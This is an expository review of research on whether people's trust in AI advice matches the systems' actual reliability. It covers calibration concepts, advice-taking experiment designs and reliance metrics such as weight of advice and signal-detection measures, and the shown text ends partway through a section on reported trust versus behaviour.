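# Trust calibration in human-AI interaction: whether users' trust follows a system's actual reliability

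## What it means for trust to match reliability

Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an automated system and how reliable the system is. Researchers in industrial automation began studying it in the 1980s, and researchers in human-computer interaction now apply much the same ideas to AI systems that give answers, forecasts and recommendations.

A letting agent asks an AI system ten questions about tenancy law and later checks every answer. Eight are right. Both wrong answers are about deposits, which came up in three of the questions. The eleventh question is also about a deposit, but the tenant is on the phone and the agent has no time to check the answer. Whether the agent should accept it depends on how often the system gets deposit questions right, but the agent's actual decision depends on what they expected beforehand and what they learned from the first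 ten answers.

Ten answers are too few to give a reliable estimate of a system's accuracy. A system that is right 60 percent of the time in the long run, with errors that fall at random, will get eight or more out of ten right about one time in six. A user who counts every correct answer accurately can therefore still end up with an estimate far from the system's long-run accuracy.

### Trust, reliance and reliability

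Reliability is how often the system is right on the task at hand, so the same system can be more reliable on one task than on another. The letting agent's system was right seven times out of seven on other topics but only one time out of three on deposits, a difference that can't be seen from its overall figure of 80 percent. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, argue more generally that trust always concerns a particular "contract", meaning something the system should do, such as give correct answers or keep data private. A person can sensibly trust a system with one contract and not with another.

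*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See whose vocabulary later work on AI still uses, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose if the agent fails. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output. Lee and See borrow a scheme from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. A person can therefore trust a system and still not use it.

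Whether people use a system is not a reliable sign of whether they trust it. A letting agent may trust a system completely on notice periods but not use it, because typing out the facts of the case takes longer than opening the handbook. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation but lack the time to engage it or find that the effort outweighs the benefit. People may also rely on a system they don't trust. A driver lost in a strange city may keep following a navigation aid that has already led into two dead ends, because the driver's own guess would probably be worse. This is why Lee and See treat self-confidence as a separate influence on reliance.

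Trust also requires something to be at stake. If a person already knows the answer, a mistake by the system does them no harm. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that experiments in which people are asked whether they trust a model on a trivial task do not evaluate trust.

Authors do not agree on this vocabulary. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 papers and found "calibrated trust", "appropriate reliance" and "warranted trust" used for overlapping ideas, some about beliefs, some about intentions and some about actions. One definition they collected equates appropriate trust with the share of tasks on which people followed the model when it was right and ignored it when it was wrong. That share is the accuracy of their final decisions, which may be worth knowing but does not measure an attitude.

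### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three properties to describe how well trust fits a system's capability. One of them, calibration, is how closely the level of trust matches the level of capability. A user who expects a system to be right 95 percent of the time over-trusts it if it is right only 80 percent of the time. A user who expects 50 percent under-trusts the same system, which Lee and See call distrust.

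Resolution is how far trust changes when reliability changes. Suppose a system gets 95 percent of routine questions right and 55 percent of unusual ones, the two kinds are equally common, and a user expects 75 percent throughout. Averaged over all questions, the user's trust is perfectly calibrated, but it is 20 points too low on routine questions and 20 points too high on unusual ones. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that a wide range of capability corresponds to a narrow range of trust.

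Specificity is how closely trust is tied to the right function or occasion. An agent whose trust has high functional specificity judges the system's answers on deposits separately from its answers on notice periods. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in the system over time. If a provider replaces the underlying model overnight, a user with low temporal specificity still bases their trust on the previous version. Lee and See compare low temporal specificity to a time delay, which can make reliance fluctuate instead of settling.

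Trust that is well calibrated on average does little to help a user decide whether to accept a particular answer. Suppose that the user would be right 60 percent of the time unaided, that the system is right 80 percent of the time, and that nothing about an answer indicates whether it is wrong. The user's best policy is to accept every answer, even though one in five will be wrong. Lee and See accept that relying on imperfect automation can be appropriate even though some outcomes will be incorrect. A single case of over-reliance (following wrong advice) or under-reliance (rejecting correct advice) therefore does not show that the user's trust is miscalibrated.

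Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, set a stricter standard. They describe good collaboration as accepting a prediction when it is correct and overriding it when it is wrong, which researchers usually call appropriate reliance. To do this, users need a cue that varies from case to case, because if they see the same kind of output every time, they have no basis for treating one answer differently from the next. Users can be very well calibrated without having such a cue.

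### Misuse and disuse

The idea that designers should calibrate trust, not simply raise it, goes back to Muir, who in 1987 proposed a model of trust between people and machines for users of decision aids. Ten years later, in *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley gave two errors in relying on automation their standard names. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads people to monitor automation poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or under-use. They added a third term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effects on the people who must work with it, and said that abuse can lead to both misuse and disuse.

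Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They illustrate disuse with paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley, and designers often produce them by ignoring how rare the danger is. If one check in a thousand has a fault, and an alarm catches 99 percent of faults but also sounds in 1 percent of the checks without one, it will sound about eleven times in a thousand checks, and about ten of those alarms will be false. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise 99 percent accuracy, while the operator correctly learns that an alarm usually means nothing. If the operator then stops responding, it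 is hard to say that their trust was badly calibrated to the alarms, even though the rare true alarm will also go unanswered.

In Lee and See's model, over-trust tends to lead to misuse and distrust to disuse. This pairing is rough, because the letting agent who reaches for the handbook trusts the system but still doesn't use it, and more trust would not change that.

### From one answer to the next

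When a person uses a system repeatedly, their trust in it develops in a loop. They start with an expectation, receive advice, decide whether to act on it, may or may not see the outcome, and bring a revised expectation to the next question.

Users can form the starting expectation without having used the system. Lee and See sort the information behind trust into performance (what the automation has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A new user has no record of performance but may have read a product description or heard colleagues' opinions, so early trust often rests on purpose and reputation.

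After that, the loop can stop reflecting the system's reliability at several points. The user's decision may not follow the expectation, as with the navigation aid. The user may never see the outcome. If the letting agent gives a tenant a wrong answer about a deposit and the tenant does not dispute it, the agent does not learn of the error. A user who does see the outcome may give it too much or too little weight.

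Trust and distrust can also reinforce themselves. People seldom use a system they distrust, Lee and See observe, so their trust has little chance to grow. People check a highly trusted system less often, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. Two operators who begin with slightly different expectations can end up with very different levels of trust in the same machine if one uses the automation and comes to trust it while the other works by hand and learns nothing about it.

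How strongly this applies depends on what a person can observe without relying on the system. An operator can watch a display that marks possible targets while ignoring its suggestions, but can see what an automatic pump controller is capable of only while it is running the pump. AI advice falls somewhere between these. The letting agent can read the answer without relying on it, but finds out whether it was right only if somebody checks or later events show it.

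### Trust that reliability causes

Trust can match reliability by accident. If the letting agent expects the system to be right 80 percent of the time because its website looks professional, and the true figure happens to be 80 percent, the agent's trust meets the definition of calibration. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Benk and Sokol, 2026) describes a stricter standard from research on automation, under which trust counts as appropriate only when the system's trustworthiness causes it.

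Jacovi and colleagues call trust warranted if the system's actual capability causes it, and distrust warranted if the system's incapacity causes it. Their example of unwarranted trust is trust that comes from a polished interface. Good interfaces and good models often go together, because a well-funded project can pay for both, but the interface does not make the predictions accurate. If a user's trust comes from the interface, making the model worse will not change that trust, so it is unwarranted even while the model performs well. The definition suggests measuring how much people trust the system, changing its real quality (by handicapping it, say, or by replacing it with an oracle that is always right), and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

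The test has to allow time for trust to adjust. A user who has learned from experience will not react to a secret change in the model until some new results come in, and a user who relies on a published evaluation will not react until someone repeats the evaluation. Even the best-founded trust would look unwarranted if it were measured a minute after the change. The test measures whether information about changes in reliability reaches the user at all, by any route.

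Mehrotra and colleagues allow that trust can be appropriate, meaning that it matches the system's actual trustworthiness, without being warranted. Keeping the two standards separate seems more useful, since even an accidental match protects the user while it lasts. The causal condition explains why the match may not last. Someone whose trust rests on a website's design has no protection if the next version of the system is worse.

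Benk and Sokol accept calibration as a useful aim for well-defined problems but object to its spread into open-ended ones. Calibration presupposes that someone can say which outputs are correct, that this benchmark doesn't change, and that the goals and options are already fixed. In their example, a hiker at a fork in the trail, with a storm approaching, asks an AI tool which way to go. It recommends the left path because it is shorter, which is true. But the path has no trees for shelter, and the hiker slips on wet ground and injures their head. The hiker was right to trust the tool's judgement of distance, but that does little to show whether taking the path was a good decision. The objection is fair, and it also affects how widely the evidence applies, since experiments on calibration need tasks with answers that the experimenter can mark.

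### How an advice-taking experiment works

A study of calibration has to establish how reliable the system is as well as how much people trust it. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023) reviewed this research in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* and left out studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation, because a rise in trust can't be judged good or bad without knowing whether the system was reliable enough to justify it. They kept 96 of more than 1,000 papers. The studies took place online or in laboratories, and none in the field.

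Much of the evidence on AI advice comes from advice-taking experiments, a design psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and then gives a final answer. In a typical example, *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), participants read short profiles and predicted, for instance, whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year or whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. They gave a first prediction and their confidence in it, saw the AI's prediction with a short explanation, and then predicted again. The experimenters chose AI models that were right on exactly 35 of 50 test cases, or 70 percent, and tasks on which unaided people score between 60 and 70 percent, so participants had good reason to hesitate between their own answer and the AI's.

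There are two reasons to collect participants' answers before showing them the AI's advice. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, warn that participants who see the advice together with the question have less reason to engage with the problem, which can artificially inflate over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, add that knowing what people would have decided alone lets the experimenter compare the result with the person alone, the AI alone, and the best possible combination of the two. Bo, Wan and Anderson also paid a bonus for accurate answers so that participants had something at stake.

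On a question with two possible answers, the informative trials are those on which the first answer and the advice differ. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lays out four patterns, which in the terms used above come to this:

| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | The person accepts right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
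| Right | Wrong | Right | The person rejects wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |

People have no reason to change their first answer when the advice agrees with it. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) reports a pre-study with ten students in which nobody changed an answer that the advice had confirmed, so its main experiment showed advice only when it differed from the participant's answer. This saves time but would be a poor way to study how trust develops, because participants never see the system agree with them and so miss many of its successes. When the answer is a number, every gap between estimate and advice is informative, and researchers can record how much the person changes the estimate.

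The design is clear because the experimenter decides how reliable the advice is and whether participants ever learn the right answer. In everyday use, many people ask an AI system before they have formed any view of their own. They also argue with it, but *Socioduality* (2026) points out that the design does not require an advisor that responds to what the person said before. In most of these experiments the advice appears automatically, so they cannot detect people who would never ask for it. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) describes an exception, a forecasting game in which participants play city managers and, in one part, must type in a code within a time limit to get the AI's advice.

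## How trust and reliance are measured

Researchers measure trust by asking people to rate it, asking them to estimate how often the AI will be right, and recording what they do with its advice. A rating shows how favourably someone regards a system. An estimate of accuracy is in the same units as reliability, so researchers can subtract one from the other. A record of behaviour shows which answers the person used, but researchers need further calculation to determine whether using them was sensible.

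### Questionnaires

A trust questionnaire asks people how much they agree with a list of statements. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used four statements rated on a seven-point scale, including "I think I can trust the AI" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind". Their 200 participants received AI advice while judging whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, and rated their trust once, after the last review.

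Other researchers ask about trust more often. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured 240 participants' general tendency to trust automation before the experiment began. They asked two questions about trust in the specific system at the start of each task and again after every trial, and gave a longer scale at the end of each task. Only ratings made after the first trial can reflect experience with the system.

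The most frequently used scale for trust in automation is a checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000, according to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of trust research on explainable AI. The checklist treats trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, and researchers often reverse the distrust scores and add them to the trust scores. If one person gives every trust and distrust item 6 out of 7 and another gives every item 4, both average about 4, although the first has strong mixed feelings and the second has no opinion. Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the checklist on 1,485 people who watched interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The answers did not fit a single scale, and separate scales for trust and distrust fitted them better.

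A single overall trust rating can't show whether trust is calibrated, even on a well-constructed scale, because it can't be converted into a percentage accuracy. In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw advice without explanations gave the AI an average of 4.45 out of 7. There is no way to tell whether that is too high. It is also unclear which accuracy the rating should match, since the AI was right on 86 percent of reviews in general, but the experimenters chose 16 reviews of which it got half right. The scale's four items were highly consistent, but this only means that people who agreed with one tended to agree with the rest.

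An overall rating also hides differences between tasks. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju scripted their AI to be right on 30 percent of grammar questions, 60 percent of travel-planning problems and 90 percent of questions about images. A final rating of 4 out of 5 would not show whether a participant had noticed these differences.

Repeated trust ratings are more informative than a single rating because they can show whether trust responds to reliability. If ratings rise when researchers make a system more accurate, it does. But there is no correct number of scale points by which ratings should rise when accuracy improves from 60 to 90 percent, so researchers can establish that trust moved in the right direction but not whether it moved far enough.

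### Stated beliefs

Asking users to estimate an AI's accuracy puts their trust and its reliability on the same scale. Biswas and colleagues asked participants to say, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to get the next question right. If someone answers 70 and the AI is right 60 percent of the time, that person over-trusts it by 10 points.

Averaging the gaps between users' expectations and a system's actual accuracy can hide large errors. If half the users of an 80 percent accurate system expect 60 percent accuracy and the other half expect 100, the average belief is right even though every user is wrong by 20 points. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people use AI recommendations, instead takes the absolute difference between each participant's belief and the AI's actual success rate, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel.

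A similar calculation, expected calibration error, handles beliefs that vary from case to case. The researcher sorts the cases into groups, compares average belief with actual accuracy in each group, and averages the absolute gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = Σ (cases in group ÷ all cases) × |accuracy in group − average belief in group|

The measured calibration error depends on how the researcher groups the cases. The user in the earlier example expects 75 percent accuracy on every question, but the system gets 95 percent of routine questions and 55 percent of unusual ones right. If the researcher groups cases by the user's stated belief, they all fall into one group with 75 percent accuracy, so the error is zero. If the researcher groups them by kind of question, belief and accuracy differ by 20 points in each group, so the error is 20 points. The measure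 detects poor resolution only if the groups separate cases where the system's reliability differs.

In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) grouped cases by the AI's confidence score, the probability it assigned to its answer being right. Each of the 200 participants saw this score and judged whether the AI was right, 50 times in a row. The researchers measured perceived accuracy as the share of "correct" judgements at each confidence level, because participants gave no numerical estimates.

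This substitution can make good judgement look like miscalibration. Suppose the AI is right in 70 percent of the cases at some confidence level. A participant trying to maximise correct judgements should say "correct" every time, and would then appear to overestimate the AI by 30 percentage points. The problem was small in this experiment because the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones well, and an ideal judge using them would have been right 97 percent of the time. It would be larger with less informative scores.

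Stated beliefs are also an imperfect measure. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju reanalyzed the 7,200 trials of their experiment and found that in 67.3 percent of them, the reported belief did not change after the participant learned whether the AI had been right. They warn against reading this as a failure to learn. A participant whose belief moves from 69 to 71 may report 70 both times, and a tired participant may leave the slider where it was.

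Studies of learning compare users' beliefs about a system with its actual reliability and also with what Bayes' rule would prescribe given the answers they have seen, because a short run of answers can mislead even a careful user.

### Recording what people do

The simplest measure of reliance is the share of trials on which people choose to use the AI. In the experiment with three tasks, for example, participants chose on each trial whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer for them.

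When the answer is a number, researchers usually calculate the weight of advice, the fraction of the distance to the AI's estimate that a person moves:

weight of advice = (initial estimate − final estimate) ÷ (initial estimate − AI estimate)

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, used weight of advice in two experiments where people estimated the chance that a couple who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. A participant who starts at 40 percent, sees the AI predict 80 and settles on 60 has moved halfway to the AI's estimate, so their weight of advice is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it fully gives 1. The figure is negative if the person moves away from the AI's estimate and above 1 if they go past it.

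The measure is unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. The slider in these experiments moved in steps of 5 points, so a participant who started at 70 and saw advice of 75 could score 2 by moving one step past the advice, or −1 by moving one step away from it. Ahn and colleagues therefore excluded all cases with a gap under 15 points. They had planned a threshold of 5, and report that the choice did not change their conclusions.

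Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice, as a fraction of the gap between the two. It doesn't measure whether the advice was good. Someone who first estimates 40, is advised 80, and settles on 60 scores 0.5 whether the right answer is 80 or 10.

An example with yes-or-no questions helps to distinguish the measures. A letting agent answers 100 questions, sees the AI's answer to each, and may then revise. The agent's first answers are right 60 times and the AI's 80 times, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 44 questions, with the AI right on 32 and the agent right on 12. They agree on the other 56, including 8 that both get wrong. The agent keeps every answer on which they agree, and switches to the AI's answer on 16 of the 32 questions where only the AI is right and on 3 of the 12 where only the agent was right.

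| Measure | Formula | Letting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the AI ÷ all answers | 75 ÷ 100 = 75% |
| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 19 ÷ 44 = 43% |
| Accuracy with initial disagreement | Right final answers after a disagreement ÷ initial disagreements | 25 ÷ 44 = 57% |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to right advice ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right | 16 ÷ 32 = 50% |
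| Relative self-reliance | Right first answers kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong | 9 ÷ 12 = 75% |

The agent's final answers match the AI's in 75 of 100 cases, but this overstates its reliance because it had already given 56 of those answers before seeing the advice. The switch fraction excludes these 56 matches, though it still counts a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) therefore treats switch fraction and weight of advice as descriptions of how much people rely on AI, and appropriate reliance as a separate property that is harder to measure.

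The example also shows a complication in measuring trust by stated beliefs. The agent could be perfectly calibrated in expecting the AI to be right 80 percent of the time, but the AI is right 73 percent of the time on the questions where they disagree, which are the only ones where the agent has a choice to make.

### The eight combinations

Researchers count over-reliance and under-reliance in different ways. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found three views of appropriate reliance, which they call traditional, appropriateness and dominance. Each view classifies the possible combinations of the user's first answer, the system's advice and the user's final answer differently.

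| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
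| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

Researchers who take the traditional view judge reliance only from the AI's advice and the person's final answer. Schemmer and colleagues introduced the appropriateness view, along with the measures relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. This view excludes every case in which the AI confirms the person's first answer. They argue that when the first answer, the advice and the final answer are all the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. They add that it matters ethically whether the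 AI's advice led someone to make a mistake or the person would have made it anyway.

The dominance view is based on whether the technology's influence on the decision was good or bad. Its labels are confusing beside the others because it uses "beneficial over-reliance" for correcting a mistake by accepting right advice, while over-reliance is an error everywhere else.

These choices greatly affect the measured rates. Under the traditional view, the letting agent's over-reliance rate is 55 percent, because the agent follows 11 of the AI's 20 wrong answers. But the agent had already got 8 of those 11 questions wrong. If over-reliance means giving up a right answer, the agent does so in 3 of the 12 possible cases, or 25 percent. The formula that Raees and Papangelis list divides the same 3 cases by all 44 disagreements, which gives 7 percent. A reader who compares over-reliance rates from two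 papers without checking the denominators could therefore find a large difference between groups that behaved identically.

### Telling right advice from wrong

If an AI is right on 80 of 100 cases and two users, Ben and Asha, each accept 80 of its answers, both rely on it exactly as often as it is right. But Ben might accept 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, while Asha accepts 76 right answers and 4 wrong ones.

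| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 80% | 0 | −0.84 |
| Asha | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 |

The last four columns come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how willing they are to say yes. The hit rate is the share of right answers that a user accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers that the user accepts. Writing z for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, the two measures are:

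d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Discrimination, d′, is zero for Ben because he accepts right and wrong answers equally often. For Asha it is 1.64 + 0.84, or about 2.5. The criterion, c, measures the general tendency to accept or reject answers. It is negative for people who lean towards accepting and positive for those who lean towards rejecting.

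Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, applied this approach to 10 existing datasets, with more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfake videos. They counted only cases in which the person's own judgement differed from the AI's. In those cases, people adopted the AI's answer 34 percent of the time when it was right and 20 percent of the time when it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.4, which means people were poor at telling right advice from wrong, and a c of about 0.6, which means they were reluctant to accept either.

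In the hotel-review experiment, participants who saw no explanations switched to the AI's answer 30 percent of the time when it was right (their relative AI reliance) and 28 percent of the time when it was wrong. The same calculation gives a d′ of about 0.04, which means they could barely tell right advice from wrong. Schemmer and colleagues took the participants' relative self-reliance of 72 percent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants kept their right answers because they kept most of their answers. Relative self-reliance is therefore easy to misread without relative AI reliance.

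Reporting only one kind of error creates the same problem. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a proposal for testing how well job candidates work with AI, points out that scoring only the errors candidates catch rewards suspicion, because a candidate who changes everything will catch them all. It proposes mixing surprising but true statements with the false ones and counting it as an error when a candidate changes a true one. Many studies of AI advice could use this remedy too. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 13 report over-reliance but only 8 report under-reliance.

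When an AI is right more often than not, anything that makes people accept more of its answers will raise a combined reliance score, whether or not they have become better at judging those answers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7 percent) as without (40.0 percent), and the effect of explanations on acceptance did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice.

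Discrimination is hard to measure for individuals because each person provides few relevant cases. In the hotel-review experiment, a participant's first answer and the AI's advice would have differed on about eight of the 16 reviews, leaving roughly four for each of the two ratios. Small numbers often produce rates of exactly 0 or 100 percent, for which d′ is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution* recommends adding half a case to the count and one to the total, so a participant who accepts correct advice in four cases out of four gets a rate of 4.5 ÷ 5, or 90 percent. This makes it possible to calculate d′, but the estimate is still very rough.

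### When matching is the wrong policy

It is tempting to conclude that people should at least accept advice as often as it is right. For someone who can't tell good advice from bad, this is a mistake. Suppose Ben is right 60 percent of the time unaided, and uses his own answer whenever he does not accept the AI's. His expected accuracy is:

accuracy = (share accepted × AI accuracy) + (share not accepted × own accuracy)

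If an AI is right 80 percent of the time and a user working alone is right 60 percent of the time, a user who accepts 80 percent of the AI's answers at random and replaces the rest with his own will get 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 60, or 76 percent, right. If he accepts all of them, he gets 80 percent right. Rejecting answers lowers his accuracy because he can't tell which ones are wrong. His accuracy changes linearly with the share he accepts, so he does best by accepting every answer if the AI is more accurate than he is, and none if it is less accurate. Schemmer and colleagues make the same point about errors that follow no detectable pattern.

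Ben still needs calibrated beliefs to know that the AI is better than he is. But he should use them to decide whether to follow the AI or his own judgment, not how often to follow the one he chooses.

Asha's position is different because her rejections fall mostly on wrong answers. Berger and colleagues give a formula for the accuracy of a person who changes an answer only after disagreeing with the AI:

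accuracy = pq + p(1 − q)(1 − F) + (1 − p)qH

Here p is the person's own accuracy, q is the AI's, and H and F are the hit and false-alarm rates when they disagree. The three terms cover cases where both are right, where the person rejects wrong advice, and where the person accepts correct advice. If Asha is also right 60 percent of the time unaided, and her rates of 95 and 20 percent hold for disagreements, her accuracy with the AI's advice is 88 percent. Ben's rates again give 76 percent.

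Counting errors can also mislead about whether someone should rely on an AI more or less. If Ben accepted 95 percent of answers at random, then on the 44 questions where he and the AI disagreed, he would wrongly accept about 11 and wrongly reject about 2. Most of his mistakes would come from over-reliance, yet he could improve only by accepting more. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* identifies the same contradiction in published experiments. In those experiments, people working with an AI do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little, but most of their losses come from accepting its mistakes.

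### Separating reliance from discrimination

The framework resolves the contradiction by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who faces the same choices and payoffs. It defines the reliance level as the probability that someone chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own. The appropriate level is the ideal decision-maker's, which need not equal the AI's accuracy.

Take 100 disagreements between letting agents and an AI, with one point for each right final answer. On 75 of the questions, about ordinary topics, the AI is right 60 times. On the other 25, about deposits, it is right only 5 times. The calculation starts from three figures:

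- The rational baseline is the better of two blanket policies. Always following the AI scores 65 and never following it scores 35, so the baseline is 65.
- The rational benchmark is the best score available to someone who uses all the information. Accepting the AI's answers on ordinary topics and rejecting them on deposits scores 60 + 20, or 80.
- The value of combining the two sources is the difference, 15 points.

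The framework then calculates the score an ideal decision-maker would get if forced to accept the same share of answers as a real person. Reliance loss is the benchmark minus this constrained score, and it comes from accepting too many or too few answers. Discrimination loss is the constrained score minus the person's actual score, and it comes from accepting the wrong answers. Both losses are divided by the value of combining, which is 15 here.

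| Agent's policy | Expected score | Best score at that reliance level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 75 answers at random | 57.5 | 80 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Accepts 50 answers, none about deposits | 65 | 65 | 1 | 0 |
| Accepts all 100 answers | 65 | 65 | 1 | 0 |

The agent who accepts 75 answers at random has the right level of reliance but the worst score. This agent ignores the topic, and telling them to trust the AI more or less would not fix this. The agent who accepts 50 answers chooses well but accepts too few, and would score higher by also accepting the other answers on ordinary topics.

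For the agent who accepts everything, the framework attributes the whole loss to over-reliance and none to discrimination, because that agent makes no selection that could be wrong. This is a weakness in the method, since an agent who did not know that deposits were a weak point could not have done better than accept everything. A discrimination loss of zero therefore does not show that a person can discriminate, and apparent over-reliance may be a sensible response to being unable to discriminate.

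The decomposition is still useful where people accept some advice and reject some. In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI's help. The researchers suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they made people over-rely on the AI. A reanalysis found that participants did rely on it somewhat too much, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. If that is right, warning people to be more sceptical would have recovered only a small part of the loss.

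In another experiment, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing from the participants' judgements. The experiment could still show whether people followed the AI enough, but it was a poor test of whether people and AI can do better together than either alone.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is unique, as with written reviews. If the researchers treat each case as fully informative, the ideal decision-maker always knows who is right, and the benchmark is higher than any real person could reach. The framework also provides a lower estimate, calculated by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group. The researchers used the high estimate in their reanalyses and checked their conclusions against the low one, but the size of a discrimination loss still depends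 partly on how much they assume people could have known.

### What experiments have measured so far

Few experiments measure reliance in detail. Raees and Papangelis searched for work published since 2018 and kept 22 studies from 729 search results, excluding those that measured only agreement, switching or accuracy. Ten of the 22 took the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view. The most common measure was the accuracy of final decisions, which 16 studies reported. Accuracy matters to the people affected by a decision, but by itself it does not show whether a person used the advice well or already knew the answer.

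Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, and about 45 percent used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. This probably affects discrimination most, since a dermatologist can notice signs of a wrong diagnosis that a crowd worker would miss. About a third of the studies used simulated AI instead of a working system. Simulation lets experimenters control when errors happen, but scripted errors may lack the patterns that people could learn to recognise in a real system.

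Raees and Papangelis found that few studies measure how reliance changes over time. Most calculate one figure for the whole session, which cannot show whether trust moves towards the AI's actual reliability. Two people who each accept 70 percent of an AI's answers over 50 trials may have changed in opposite directions, one falling from 90 percent to 50 and the other rising from 50 to 90. Li and Steyvers instead compared the first ten trials with the last ten, and Biswas and colleagues asked for a new belief after every answer.

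## Whether people act on the trust they report

People who give an automated system high trust ratings tend to rely on it only slightly more than people who give it low ones. Researchers usually express the link as a correlation, r, which is 1 when two measures rise together in perfect proportion, 0 when they have no linear connection, and −1 when one falls in perfect proportion as the other rises.

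Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected 25 correlations between people's trust in automation and how often they used it or followed its advice. The correlations averaged about .15, so differences in trust account for roughly 2 percent of the variation in reliance. If both measures follow a normal distribution, a person with above-average trust has a 55 percent chance of above-average reliance, compared with 50 percent if trust and reliance were unrelated.

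Correlations between reported trust and reliance ranged from −.23 to .71. The highest came from an experiment with six people, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −.24 to .97. Small samples alone don't explain the variation, because samples of 70 or more people still produced correlations from −.22 to .45. The link between trust and reliance seems to depend on the situation.

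Trust and reliance could respond to the same events even if the correlation between them across people is low. A later review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), looked at experiments that varied the automation's reliability. Greater reliability raised both trust and reliance, but trust ratings rose twice as fast.

### Answering before seeing the advice

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, compared people's trust ratings with their behaviour. They recruited 300 people online, of whom 298 finished, and asked them to imagine working in a university's student support office. Participants read about the grades, family background and tuition debts of 15 second-year students and judged whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI system predicted each student's outcome and was right about 11 of the 15.

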